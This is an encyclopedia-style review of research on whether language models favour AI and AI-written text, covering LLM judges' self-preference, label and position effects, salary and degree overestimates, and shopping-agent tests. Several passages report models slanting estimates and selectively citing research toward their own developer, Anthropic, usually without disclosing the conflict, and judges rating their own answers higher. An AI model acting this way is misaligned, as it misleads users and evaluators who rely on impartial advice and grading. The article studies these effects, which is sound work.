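# Pro-AI bias: do language models favor AI and AI-written text?

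## What counts as a bias toward AI

A large language model (LLM) learns to predict text and then, in further training, to answer questions and act as an assistant. People use LLMs to summarize news, compare products, give career advice and grade the work of other models. Researchers have asked whether LLMs favor AI in these tasks. The question covers three separate tendencies.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a daily news bulletin, and half of the day's articles praise AI while half criticize it. A bulletin that dwells on the praise and plays down the criticism would show a bias toward AI. Anthropic looked for this effect in its Claude 4 models and reported that it found none in their system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results).

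*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) reported that when an AI assistant chooses between two products, one described by a person and the other by a language model, it picks the one with the model-written description more often than people do.

The last example comes from a set of real conversations. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see the user's surroundings and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave only a list. The human evaluation favored the plain list. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) reports that GPT-4 favored its own answer when it compared the two. A model used to score or compare texts is called an LLM judge. It usually receives a question and two answers labeled A and B, with no author names, and returns A, B or a tie.

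The news bulletin would show *pro-AI bias*, which means treating AI, as a subject or as an option, more favorably than a stated benchmark warrants. The shopping assistant shows *AI–AI bias*, a language model's tendency to prefer things described in model-written text more strongly than people do. GPT-4's verdict on the blue items illustrates *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output, or output labeled as its own, higher than the quality warrants.

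Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose a language model wrote a polished essay against AI. A selector (a model that chooses between texts, as opposed to the generator that writes them) with a pro-AI bias would mark the essay down for its argument, while one with an AI–AI bias would mark it up for its prose. A model might also overrate its own answers and underrate those of every other model, which is hardly a preference for AI in general. Or it might overrate all model prose equally, so that its own text gains no advantage over another model's. A researcher who compares a model's own text only with human text cannot distinguish this last case from a special preference for the model's own text.

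### What to measure a preference against

A model that often recommends AI is not necessarily biased. AI may be a good career choice, and leaving it off a list of promising careers might make the list worse. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their top five options in investment, study, careers and startups, and most of the lists included AI. They call this "AI prominence" rather than bias, because no authoritative list specifies how often AI should appear.

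The same caution applies to prose. If the model wrote the clearer description, a sensible buyer may prefer it, and if a strong model's answer is the best, its high mark for itself is correct. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this objection to raw self-preference scores, because the gap between the marks a judge gives itself and the marks it gives others can reflect both favoritism and quality. Whether a preference counts as a bias therefore depends on the benchmark used.

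Where recorded outcomes exist, they are the most reliable benchmark. Trabelsi and colleagues used US Department of Labor wage records to match 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 non-AI jobs of the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level, then had the models estimate the salaries. They measured bias as the difference between the errors on the two groups, so a model that overestimates AI salaries by 10% and the matched salaries by 5% is biased toward AI, but one that overestimates every salary by 5% is not. A second test used the number of degrees and other credentials that AI programs and related computing programs had awarded.

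No such record exists for how good a career will turn out to be, so this benchmark cannot show whether the advice was sound. The wage records list the prevailing wage, a standard rate for the type of job and its location, which can differ from what the employer actually pays. If AI jobs pay further above the standard rate than other jobs do, a model that estimated actual salaries correctly would look biased toward AI.

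In a follow-up, Trabelsi and colleagues changed only the job title, which isolates its effect on the estimate. This does not show that the new estimate is wrong, because nobody knows what the job would have paid under the other title. They therefore compared the effect with the pay gap between the matched jobs in the records.

There is no record to consult for advertisements and abstracts, so Laurito and colleagues used human choices as the baseline. Research assistants chose between paired descriptions without knowing which one a model had written. If people choose the model's version 60% of the time and models choose it 80% of the time, the bias is the extra 20 percentage points. The reasoning is that people should also notice any real sign of quality in the prose.

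That assumption can fail in two ways. A model may notice a merit in a scientific abstract that a non-specialist misses, in which case the gap exaggerates the bias. Or people may also be swayed by fluent machine prose, in which case the subtraction removes the error they share with the model. Laurito and colleagues partly want that second result, because they want to separate AI–AI bias from a general "AI charisma" that works on everybody. A more practical weakness is that only 13 assistants, six for each type of text, stood in for actual users. Laurito and colleagues call the test preliminary.

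Wataoka and colleagues measure a judge's favoritism toward its own answers by taking the rate at which it agrees with people who preferred its answer and subtracting the rate at which it agrees with people who preferred the other answer. A judge that is equally accurate in both cases scores zero, whether that accuracy is high or low. The score therefore separates favoritism from general inaccuracy, provided that the human verdicts are sound.

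When answers can be checked, researchers can assess a judge's choices without relying on human taste. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used math problems, factual multiple-choice questions, and programming tasks with automatic tests. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. They call self-preference legitimate when the judge picks its own correct answer and harmful when it picks its own wrong one.

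Even when an answer key shows that a judge preferred its own wrong answer, the cause is unclear. A judge that made an algebra mistake in its answer may well repeat it when grading, and so prefer the wrong answer without favoring itself. Most of what LLM judges grade also has no answer key. For open-ended replies, *Beyond the Surface* instead uses "gold judgments", a separate set of verdicts that stand in for true quality, and subtracts them from the judge's scores for its own work. Any bias in the gold judgments therefore carries over into the result.

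The remaining method keeps the text the same and changes only the name of its author. This is the cleanest of these designs because differences in quality cannot explain a difference in scores. But it is narrower than it seems, because it measures only how the author's name affects the score.

### The author label and the style

A model can respond to being told that an AI wrote a text, or to how AI text reads even when it isn't told who wrote it. Experiments with labels measure the first response. One response can be favorable to AI text while the other is unfavorable.

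In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 write its own versions of thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells one trivial story in many styles. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose which of the two passages better fitted each style. The passages carried no author names, the true names, or swapped names.

| Share choosing GPT-4's passage | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
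|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

Without labels, the models had no preference. Labels moved their choices by 34 points, compared with 14 for people, and always toward the text labeled as human-written. This held even when the AI label read "written by an award-winning AI".

A model can rate text lower when it is labeled AI-generated and still prefer text written by AI. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate how much they trusted answers to 150 health questions, some written by health professionals and some by GPT-4o. The researchers varied the label and the true author independently. The models rated the same answer higher under a human label, but they also rated GPT-4o's answers higher than the professionals' answers, whatever the label. Forty human participants showed both effects too, so the preference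 for GPT-4o's answers may reflect their quality.

Laurito and colleagues did not tell the models who wrote each text, so their finding concerns style. They did not test whether the models recognized which texts were machine-written, and their definition of the bias does not require them to.

Labels can also affect how models rate one another's work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each pick sets of 20 story elements from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated one another's sets on a seven-point scale. They rated a set 0.43 points higher when it was labeled "your own selection" than when it was labeled "another language model", whoever had picked it. Some judges raised the scores of sets labeled as their own, some lowered the scores of the rest,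 and most did both. Both labels refer to a language model, so this is self-preference without any preference for AI over people.

The effect of a label can also depend on which model it names. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that the name "Gemini" lowered scores. Text by Claude went from 60% under its true name to about 18% under Gemini's. A label effect may therefore reflect a brand's reputation. The strength of these effects also depends on the task. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), source cues biased people's judgments of logical fallacies more than LLMs' judgments.

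An apparent preference for AI text could be, in part, a preference for its formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the markdown. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

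A more general suggestion is that models like what is familiar to them. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a model. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each token, a word or part of one). For a text of N words, perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word | the words before it) ).

If the model gave each word in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10; at one in two, it is 2. A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. Wataoka and colleagues propose that this is the source of self-preference. They suggest that a judge favors low-perplexity text from any author, so it can favor its own work without recognizing it. AI–AI bias and self-preference could then share a cause, since models with similar training may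 assign low perplexity to one another's text. They would still be different biases, and a judge might favor its own text more than perplexity alone would explain.

### The order of the options

First-item bias, a tendency to choose whichever option comes first, also affects every experiment that offers a choice of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of its judges favored the first position. The paper also raised the question of self-preference but had too little data to settle it. The standard remedy for first-item bias is to show each pair twice, once in each order.

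Laurito and colleagues give an example. Suppose that a selector takes the first item 80% of the time, whatever it is, and in the other 20% of cases chooses the model-written text nine times out of ten. Over both orders the model text comes first half of the time, so the measured share is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40 + 0.18 = 58%.

With the model text always first, the same selector would have chosen it 98% of the time, and with the model text always second, 18%. Showing both orders gets rid of these absurd figures. But a preference of 90%, where the selector attends to the text at all, now looks like a mild 58%. In general, if a share f of the choices goes to the first item regardless, and a share q of the rest goes to the model text, then

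measured share − 50% = (1 − f) × (q − 50%).

First-item bias thus moves a preference toward 50% but cannot create or reverse one, as long as both orders appear equally often. In the example, the preference falls from 90% to 58%.

The authors say that the true bias in such a case "could be as high as 90%", but this assumes that the selector would have shown the same preference in the 80% of cases it decided by position. If it decides by position mainly when the two texts seem equally good, 58% describes its bias more fairly, and 90% applies only to the pairs with a clear winner.

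The effect of order varies considerably. In the *PNAS* study, GPT-4 chose the first film in 73% of comparisons but slightly favored the second scientific paper. Among newer judges, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half, and found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Soumik found almost no effect when the two answers were identical, though his judges could also declare a tie. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to favor the second option. In 794 of the 908 comparisons it decided inconsistently when the order changed, it chose whichever option came second both times.

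Many verdicts can also be unstable even when the average is near zero. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges chose the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot for 4.2%, and they kept their verdict after a swap in only 64.8%. Chen and colleagues count two opposite verdicts as a tie, which keeps position from deciding the winner but discards any weak preference the judge may have had.

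## Do models speak and advise too favorably about AI?

Pro-AI bias could take several forms. A model might praise AI as a technology, for example by promising more cures than the evidence supports. It might steer people toward AI when they ask what to study or where to invest. Or it might support the interests of AI systems themselves, for example by arguing that nobody should be able to shut them down. A model could show one of these biases without the others, such as by telling a student to learn machine learning while arguing against any rights for AI systems. Most of the evidence concerns praise and advice. No study discussed here directly tests support for the interests of AI systems, although Anthropic designed its test with such self-interest in mind.

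### Reporting both sides

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives two reasons why a model might portray AI too positively. One is "some kind of self-interest". The other is that much of the training data in effect teaches the model that it has good qualities such as helpfulness, and the model might generalize this favorable view to AI as a whole.

Anthropic collected 30 opinionated articles and social media posts from a short period. They covered similar topics but argued for or against AI, or for expanding or restricting its use. Anthropic then drew many smaller subsets, presented each as recent news, and asked the model to summarize it for a user's daily bulletin. Every version of Claude it tested mentioned the positive and negative pieces equally often. The test covers how models portray AI as a technology, but not how they respond to requests for advice.

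Anthropic calls this a small exploratory study, and the system card does not give the number of summaries, the rates of mention or a margin of error. If the bulletins contained 100 mentions, an even split would be compatible with a true share between about 40% and 60%. If each subset held only four articles and the bulletin had room for all of them, any model would mention both subsets equally, whatever its leanings. An equal count is also neutral only if the two subsets were equally newsworthy.

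Counting mentions also misses most of the ways a writer can slant a summary. For example, a bulletin could cover two articles favorable to AI and two critical ones, but open with the favorable pair, give each a full paragraph with its best argument, and cover the other two in a closing sentence about critics who "remain concerned". The count would still be equal, so detecting the slant would require scoring the tone, the order, the space given to each article and how accurately the summary conveys its argument. Even a fair bulletin would not show the model's own stance, because the task is to report what other people think.

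Although the pro-AI test is small, Anthropic (2025) cited it in an October 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued there, among other things, that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. A footnote lists the test among the four assessments most likely to have exposed hidden goals, along with automated audits, manual investigations of the model's goals and a company-wide testing exercise.

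METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, received the exact texts and prompts, but the public report does not reproduce them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) confirms that METR received sample data from the Claude 4 alignment assessments. The review mostly agrees with the claim about goals but never discusses the news test. METR objected that a model might recognize a test without its written reasoning showing this. This objection probably applies less to a request for a news summary, which looks more like ordinary use than most safety tests do.

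### Recommendations, salaries and degrees

Trabelsi and colleagues asked 11 models for recommendations, using 20 questions in five wordings each, such as "What are the top 5 skills to learn right now?" The models had to answer from memory, without search tools and with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. AI appeared in 75% of the 1,100 lists they produced, and where it appeared, its highest entry had a mean rank of 1.23, so it usually came first. Almost every list of startup ideas or things to study included AI, compared with 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists.

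Trabelsi and colleagues call the result of this advice test prominence, not bias. All 100 prompts ask for the "top", "best", "leading", "strongest" or "most promising" options at the present moment. A human careers adviser might well put AI first in reply to such a question in 2026, and the study has no human answers for comparison. It also cites a concurrent anonymous paper, *Where Do LLMs Learn to Recommend AI?* (2026), which found that superlatives and phrases like "right now" make models recommend AI more often. The prompts also contain nothing about the person asking, and someone who wants secure work outdoors might receive quite different suggestions.

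The salary test measured whether the models also misestimate pay. The wage records come from applications for H-1B visas, which US employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. Each model received a job's title, occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions, and gave a single salary estimate. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the matched jobs. After adjustment for the matching, the difference was 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 8.8).

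For the title experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues took the 495 matched pairs of one AI job and one non-AI job, and showed the models each title with each job's details. The AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, but the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more in the records. Suppose a non-AI job pays $100,000 and the model estimates this correctly. The matching AI job would pay about $102,700 according to the records, but the model would predict about $110,200, which is $7,500, or 7.3%, too high.

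The 2.7% may understate the real premium, however, because the records give prevailing wages, not actual pay. The researchers also matched the jobs on occupation, state and wage level, which left little room for an AI premium to appear. The 10.2% effect of the title is solid, but the share of it that is error is less certain than the comparison suggests.

A language model sorted the job titles into AI and non-AI jobs, and a human expert who did not see its labels agreed on 190 of the 200 titles checked. But the experiment replaced the whole title, because the data had too few pairs that differed only in a term such as "AI". So some of the increase could come from other words in the title.

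The test with academic programs avoids the problem of prevailing wages because the outcome is a count of degrees and other credentials. It also addresses the concern that models overrate high technology in general, because the comparison programs are all in computing. The data cover 304 yearly records of AI programs and 304 of neighboring programs, such as computer science and cybersecurity, from 2022 to 2024. Trabelsi and colleagues matched the records on the type, size and region of the institution, the level of the award and the number of awards in the previous year. They gave the models the previous year's number and asked for the current year's.

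Many programs had awarded nothing, so an ordinary percentage error was impossible to calculate. The researchers added one to both counts and took the logarithm of their ratio:

error = log( (1 + predicted awards) / (1 + actual awards) ).

By this measure, the models overestimated AI programs 28% more than the others (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). If the models correctly predicted nine awards for a computing program, they would on average predict about 12 for an AI program that also made nine.

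This result is less stable than the one for salaries. The excess falls to 15% among programs with a record from the previous year, so part of it comes from new programs, for which the models had no recent count. Of the three years, only 2024 shows a statistically significant effect on its own. Two models also contribute a lot to the excess, which is 19% without them.

| Model | Lists that include AI | Extra overestimate of AI salaries (percentage points) | Extra overestimate of AI programs |
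|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71% | 18.9 | 26% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 73% | 8.8 | 74% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65% | 8.1 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 8.0 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85% | 7.4 | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81% | 5.9 | 10% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86% | 5.8 | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81% | 5.6 | 7% |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 57% | 5.0 | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 4.6 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 4.6 | 13% |

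Every model leans toward AI in both tests that have a benchmark. But a model's rank in one column poorly predicts its rank in another, with rank correlations between about −0.3 and 0.2. If some models had a stronger general bias toward AI than others, these correlations would probably be higher. The low correlations could also be due to noise, since the program result for five of the 11 models is compatible with no effect.

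### Attitudes, choices and hidden preferences

Another approach is to survey models directly. *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025) gave seven models 39 questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The questions covered topics such as excitement, trust, safety and jobs, with answers on a five-point scale. The models averaged between 3.32 and 4.12, while three groups of people averaged 2.97. GPT-4 was the most positive.

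These are opinions about a technology that did not exist, so the human average measures public feeling, not the truth. The models are also old. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, a 2026 account of the project, dates the questioning to January 2024. It also reports that commercial models were more favorable to AGI than open-source ones, and that the most favorable model came from a company whose stated mission is to build AGI, though it adds that this does not prove intent.

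What a model says about AI may not match what it chooses. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested eight models on whether to delegate a task to a human expert or to an algorithm. Asked directly how much they trusted each, the models gave the human expert higher ratings, much as people do in earlier surveys. When the models instead saw examples of how well both had performed and had to choose, their choices did not follow those ratings. Trabelsi and colleagues describe the result as a preference for the algorithm. A survey of attitudes alone would have suggested the opposite bias. (Many of the algorithms that people consult are much simpler than a language model, so this is at most indirect evidence about AI.)

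Trabelsi and colleagues cite a more general study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), as evidence that a model's underlying preferences can influence its advice.

A model's preference can also shift its estimates without the user knowing. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user mentioned a possible investment in a named AI company, then asked for the probability that the "AI bubble" would pop within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their own developer. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favored Anthropic in a second test, where a tweet merely tagged the company and the user asked whether anyone at all would reach AGI with language models. This makes it less likely that the Claude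 models favored Anthropic in the first test only because they took the question to be about the company's own prospects.

In a third test, the user had an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer from another company, and asked only for research on how much interesting work matters. One paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper in a way that made taking the offer sound better when the offer came from Anthropic. Counting mentions, as in the news test, would have revealed the selective citation but not the change in description.

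These results concern loyalty to a company. A model that favored AI in general would give a low probability of a crash whichever company the user named, so a comparison between companies would not reveal that bias. Betley and colleagues also developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of developers. They do show that a model's answers can depend on who benefits, often without any warning to the user. In the job test, most models mentioned a possible bias less than 1% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was the exception and mentioned a conflict of interest in more than half of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic.

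### How the null result fits with the others

Anthropic's finding and that of Trabelsi and colleagues can both be true. The news test asked for a relay of material, half of which was critical of AI, whereas the salary test required the model to give its own estimate. A model that overestimates AI salaries can still summarize an article critical of AI.

The two studies also tested different models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and other versions available by May 2025, while the later study's only Claude model was Claude Sonnet 5. That model overestimated AI programs more than any other model did and put AI in 79% of its lists. Training may have changed between the two generations, but such a change isn't needed to explain the different results. An average salary error of a few percent shows up across thousands of numerical estimates, but a small count of mentions would probably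 miss a bias of that size.

### Possible causes

The best-supported explanation is enthusiasm for AI in the training data. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that news and public discussion associate AI with growth and future value, and that models learn this association. This would explain why the effect appeared in every model they tested, regardless of developer. In the title experiment, models with downloadable weights raised their estimates by 10.5% and closed models by 9.5%. It could also explain the split that Bo and colleagues found, because people write both that they distrust algorithms and that algorithms perform well. The evidence is circumstantial, since none of these studies varied the training data.

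Trabelsi and colleagues also suggest that the lean toward AI may come from the model's identity as an AI assistant, which developers usually state in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Their own tests weigh against a strong version of this idea, because the lean appeared even though the system prompts didn't call the model an AI assistant. The prompt in the programs test introduced the model as "a numerical forecasting system", and the one in the recommendation test contained only instructions on how to answer. An identity learned in training could still have an effect without a reminder, and so could the flattering self-image that Anthropic proposed. But if a model simply attributed its own good qualities to other machines, it should not rate human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms.

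Preference training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people like, is a more plausible explanation for the recommendations than for the numbers. Raters may see a list headed by AI as ambitious and up to date, but they have a less obvious reason to prefer an answer that overstates the number of degrees a small college awards by three. All 11 models had been trained as assistants, so the study cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of the text they originally learned from.

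Self-interest fits the pattern worst. Nothing obvious follows for a model from a high guess about last year's degrees, whereas a daily news bulletin is a good place to win people over to AI, and there Anthropic found no slant. Loyalty to the developer does not explain the estimates either. GPT and Gemini models overestimated AI salaries, yet the GPT and Gemini models in Betley and colleagues' questions about the AI bubble did not favor their own companies. (The two studies used different versions, so the comparison is a loose one.)

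Running Trabelsi and colleagues' title experiment on a model before and after its training as an assistant could help to separate these causes. If the AI title already raises the estimate by 10% before this training, the cause lies in the text the model learned from. If the effect appears only afterwards, preference training or the assistant identity becomes the better explanation.

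## Preference for text written by language models

A model can favor AI even when nothing in its input mentions AI. Laurito and colleagues modeled their test of this on hiring discrimination experiments. In one such experiment, Swedish employers received identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arabic-sounding names, so any difference in response had to come from the name. Laurito and colleagues varied the prose style instead of the name. Their result is harder to interpret because style can make a description better or worse, while a name is no evidence of an applicant's skill.

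### The experiment

The researchers collected 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries. For each product, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a list of features without the sales language, and a model then wrote a new description from the title and the list. For each paper, a model wrote a new abstract from the full text without the original abstract. The prompt limited the length because the models' abstracts were otherwise two or three times as long as the originals. For each film, a model wrote a summary from only the title and year, relying on what it had learned about the film in training.

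Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote the descriptions and also acted as selectors. Each selector received a human-written and a model-written description of the same item, in both orders to offset first-item bias, and recommended a product, a paper for a literature review, or a film to buy. In the product prompt, as worded in an earlier draft by Laurito and colleagues, the client wants a decision, so the model has to pick one "even if the product being described is more or less functionally identical".

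The 13 research assistants who made the same choices saw only the descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the comparison with people covers just those two models.

| Item | Author of the model text | Models choosing it | People choosing it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
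| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The last column shows the bias as Laurito and colleagues define it. The bias is very large for products, modest for papers, and absent for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the summary. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) recalculated the results from the raw counts and found that every selector exceeded the human rate for products by at least 26 points, so the product result does not come from one or two unusual models.

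### From a gap to a bias

A difference between models and people is not yet a mistake by the models. The argument that it is one runs roughly as follows.

1. The two descriptions present the same item with the same content.
2. The selector has to choose the better item, not the better piece of writing.
3. Style is therefore no reason to prefer one item, unless it carries a real sign of quality.
4. Any such sign would sway human judges too, so the human rate is the most that quality can explain.
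5. Models choose the model's version more often than people do.

If all this holds, the excess has two possible explanations. The selector may treat prose style as evidence about the item, which is bad reasoning, or it may favor model-written prose for its own sake, which interferes with the task.

The claim that the two texts have the same content is most convincing for products, because the writing model worked from the seller's list of features. It is least convincing for films, because a model that writes from memory may omit or invent a subplot, and the selector could then be choosing between two somewhat different stories.

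Style can also be fair evidence, because an abstract is a sample of the paper's prose and a clear abstract may well indicate a clear paper. Laurito and colleagues made this point in their earlier draft and called the result for papers inconclusive, but the published article counts all three experiments as evidence of bias.

Both descriptions are of the same product, so the buyer loses nothing whichever one the model picks. The experiment therefore shows only how models break a tie. A tie-break that nearly always goes against human sellers would certainly cost them sales, but the experiment does not show how much quality a model would give up, or how much more it would pay, for a product with a model-written description.

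*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight competing products with prices, ratings and reviews. The researchers had an AI seller rewrite one product's description using sales data. On average, the rewrite raised that product's market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent, and the gain was statistically significant in a quarter of the experiments. This effect is much smaller than the gap between 89% and 36%, even though the seller was deliberately writing for AI buyers. The study had no human shoppers for comparison, so the gain may partly reflect better descriptions.

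### The human benchmark

The argument depends most on the assumption that quality can explain a model's preference for LLM-written text only to the extent that people share that preference. But the model might be a better judge than people are, and Laurito and colleagues conceded in the draft that LLMs may be "superhuman" shoppers. For products this seems unlikely. The model's description took its facts from the seller's text, so it contained little more for a sharper reader to discover, and people mostly did not choose it. The possibility is more serious for scientific abstracts, because the research assistants who judged them were not specialists.

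Six judges for each type of item is also a very small sample. If judges differ in how often they choose model text, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average of six judges extends about 16 points either way, however many pairs each one judges. An error of that size would hardly matter to a gap of 53 points, but it could account for the whole gap for films and most of the gap for papers.

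Larger groups of people have chosen model-written text more often. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 5,400 judgments from online workers who did not know which of two texts a model had written. The workers chose the model's text 51% of the time for rephrased passages, 55% for news summaries and 51% for persuasive writing. They were judging writing rather than choosing a product, so the figures don't transfer directly to product descriptions. Still, if the true human rate for GPT-4's product descriptions were 55% rather than 36%, the gap between the human and model rates would be 34 points.

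The choice of human judges also matters. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked trained writers and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from a prompt alone, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases, while lay judges preferred the AI writing. A model that prefers AI prose would therefore look heavily biased when compared with experts, but might not look biased at all when compared with lay readers.

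Human judges may have a bias of their own, which would set the ceiling too low. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI in global health, the odds of a higher rating from human raters were 2.65 times as great for human-written answers, though those answers may have been better. When models rated answers from their own model family, the odds ratio was 1.66 for Gemini and 1.23 for GPT-5, where 1 would mean no preference. Withholding the author's name only partly solves the problem, because people can sometimes recognize AI text. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written short justifications of moral and other choices. They were right more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time, and showed a systematic bias against AI. If Laurito and colleagues' human assistants recognized chatbot prose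 in the product ads and marked it down, part of the 53 points reflects their bias rather than the models'.

The published figures may also slightly exaggerate the gap between people and the selectors, if they count answers the way the earlier draft did. In that draft, Laurito and colleagues included people's "no preference" answers in the total but excluded the selectors' unclear answers. If 36 of 100 people's answers favor the model's text, 54 favor the seller's and 10 favor neither, the model's share is 36% of all answers but 40% of actual choices.

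None of these problems comes close to removing the product result. For papers and films, the human sample is too small to say much.

### Better writing, or just more praise

Another objection, from Yu's (2025) letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, is that human text, especially by amateurs, may be less polished than a model's, so some of the preference could reflect a real difference in quality. Yu suggested adding texts by expert writers. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that experts had typically written the product descriptions and abstracts already, since online sellers often hire professionals. They added that the purpose of the human comparison is to catch differences in quality.

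The second answer is better. Nobody has graded the 109 listings for skill, and the fact that sellers often hire professionals isn't evidence about these particular listings. The original article calls them "classified ads" and traces them to the site's "user-base", which sounds more like amateurs.

Models may also favor text that contains praise, whoever writes it. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how AI agents choose between software tools from their descriptions. All five models in its first study favored sales copy over a neutral description. In a later experiment with two models, adding several phrases of uncheckable praise together raised the share of trials in which the agent picked a tool by about 43 percentage points. If GPT-4 writes more enthusiastic ads than sellers do, a preference for enthusiasm could produce much of the product gap.

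The earlier draft contains some evidence against this. Laurito and colleagues noticed that one of their prompts produced overstated descriptions, so they tried another that did not ask for an attractive text. The models preferred the model-written descriptions with both prompts, though the second may not have removed all the praise. A cleaner test would compare effusive ads by human copywriters with plain descriptions by a model.

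### Newer models and other tasks

The five models date from 2023 and 2024. None of the later studies discussed here repeats the experiment on newer models with a human baseline, and Żatuchin reanalyzed the original data. Related tests give mixed results.

The eight models in Sun and colleagues' study preferred GPT-4o's health answers to professionals', but so did people. In Haverals and Martin's unlabeled test, models had no preference between GPT-4's literary passages and Queneau's. This result makes it unlikely that models always prefer model-written prose. It also fits Yu's suggestion about expert writers, since Queneau was a far better stylist than the average online seller. However, if Queneau's passages were better than GPT-4's, a bias toward model-written prose could have offset the difference in quality.

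In the simulated peer review process of *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers favored the LLM-written paper in 66% of comparisons with a human-written paper on the same topic, and the human-written paper in 26%. They accepted 78% of the LLM-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. These rates alone don't show whether the reviewers were biased or the LLM-written papers were better.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, show that simple comparisons of review scores can be misleading. They analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine learning conferences, and used vocabulary to estimate how much of each text an LLM had written. At one conference, ICLR, reviewers who used an LLM rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point gap looks like favoritism, but when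 the researchers compared only reviews of the same paper, it shrank to about 0.10 and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Among accepted papers, they found no significant difference.

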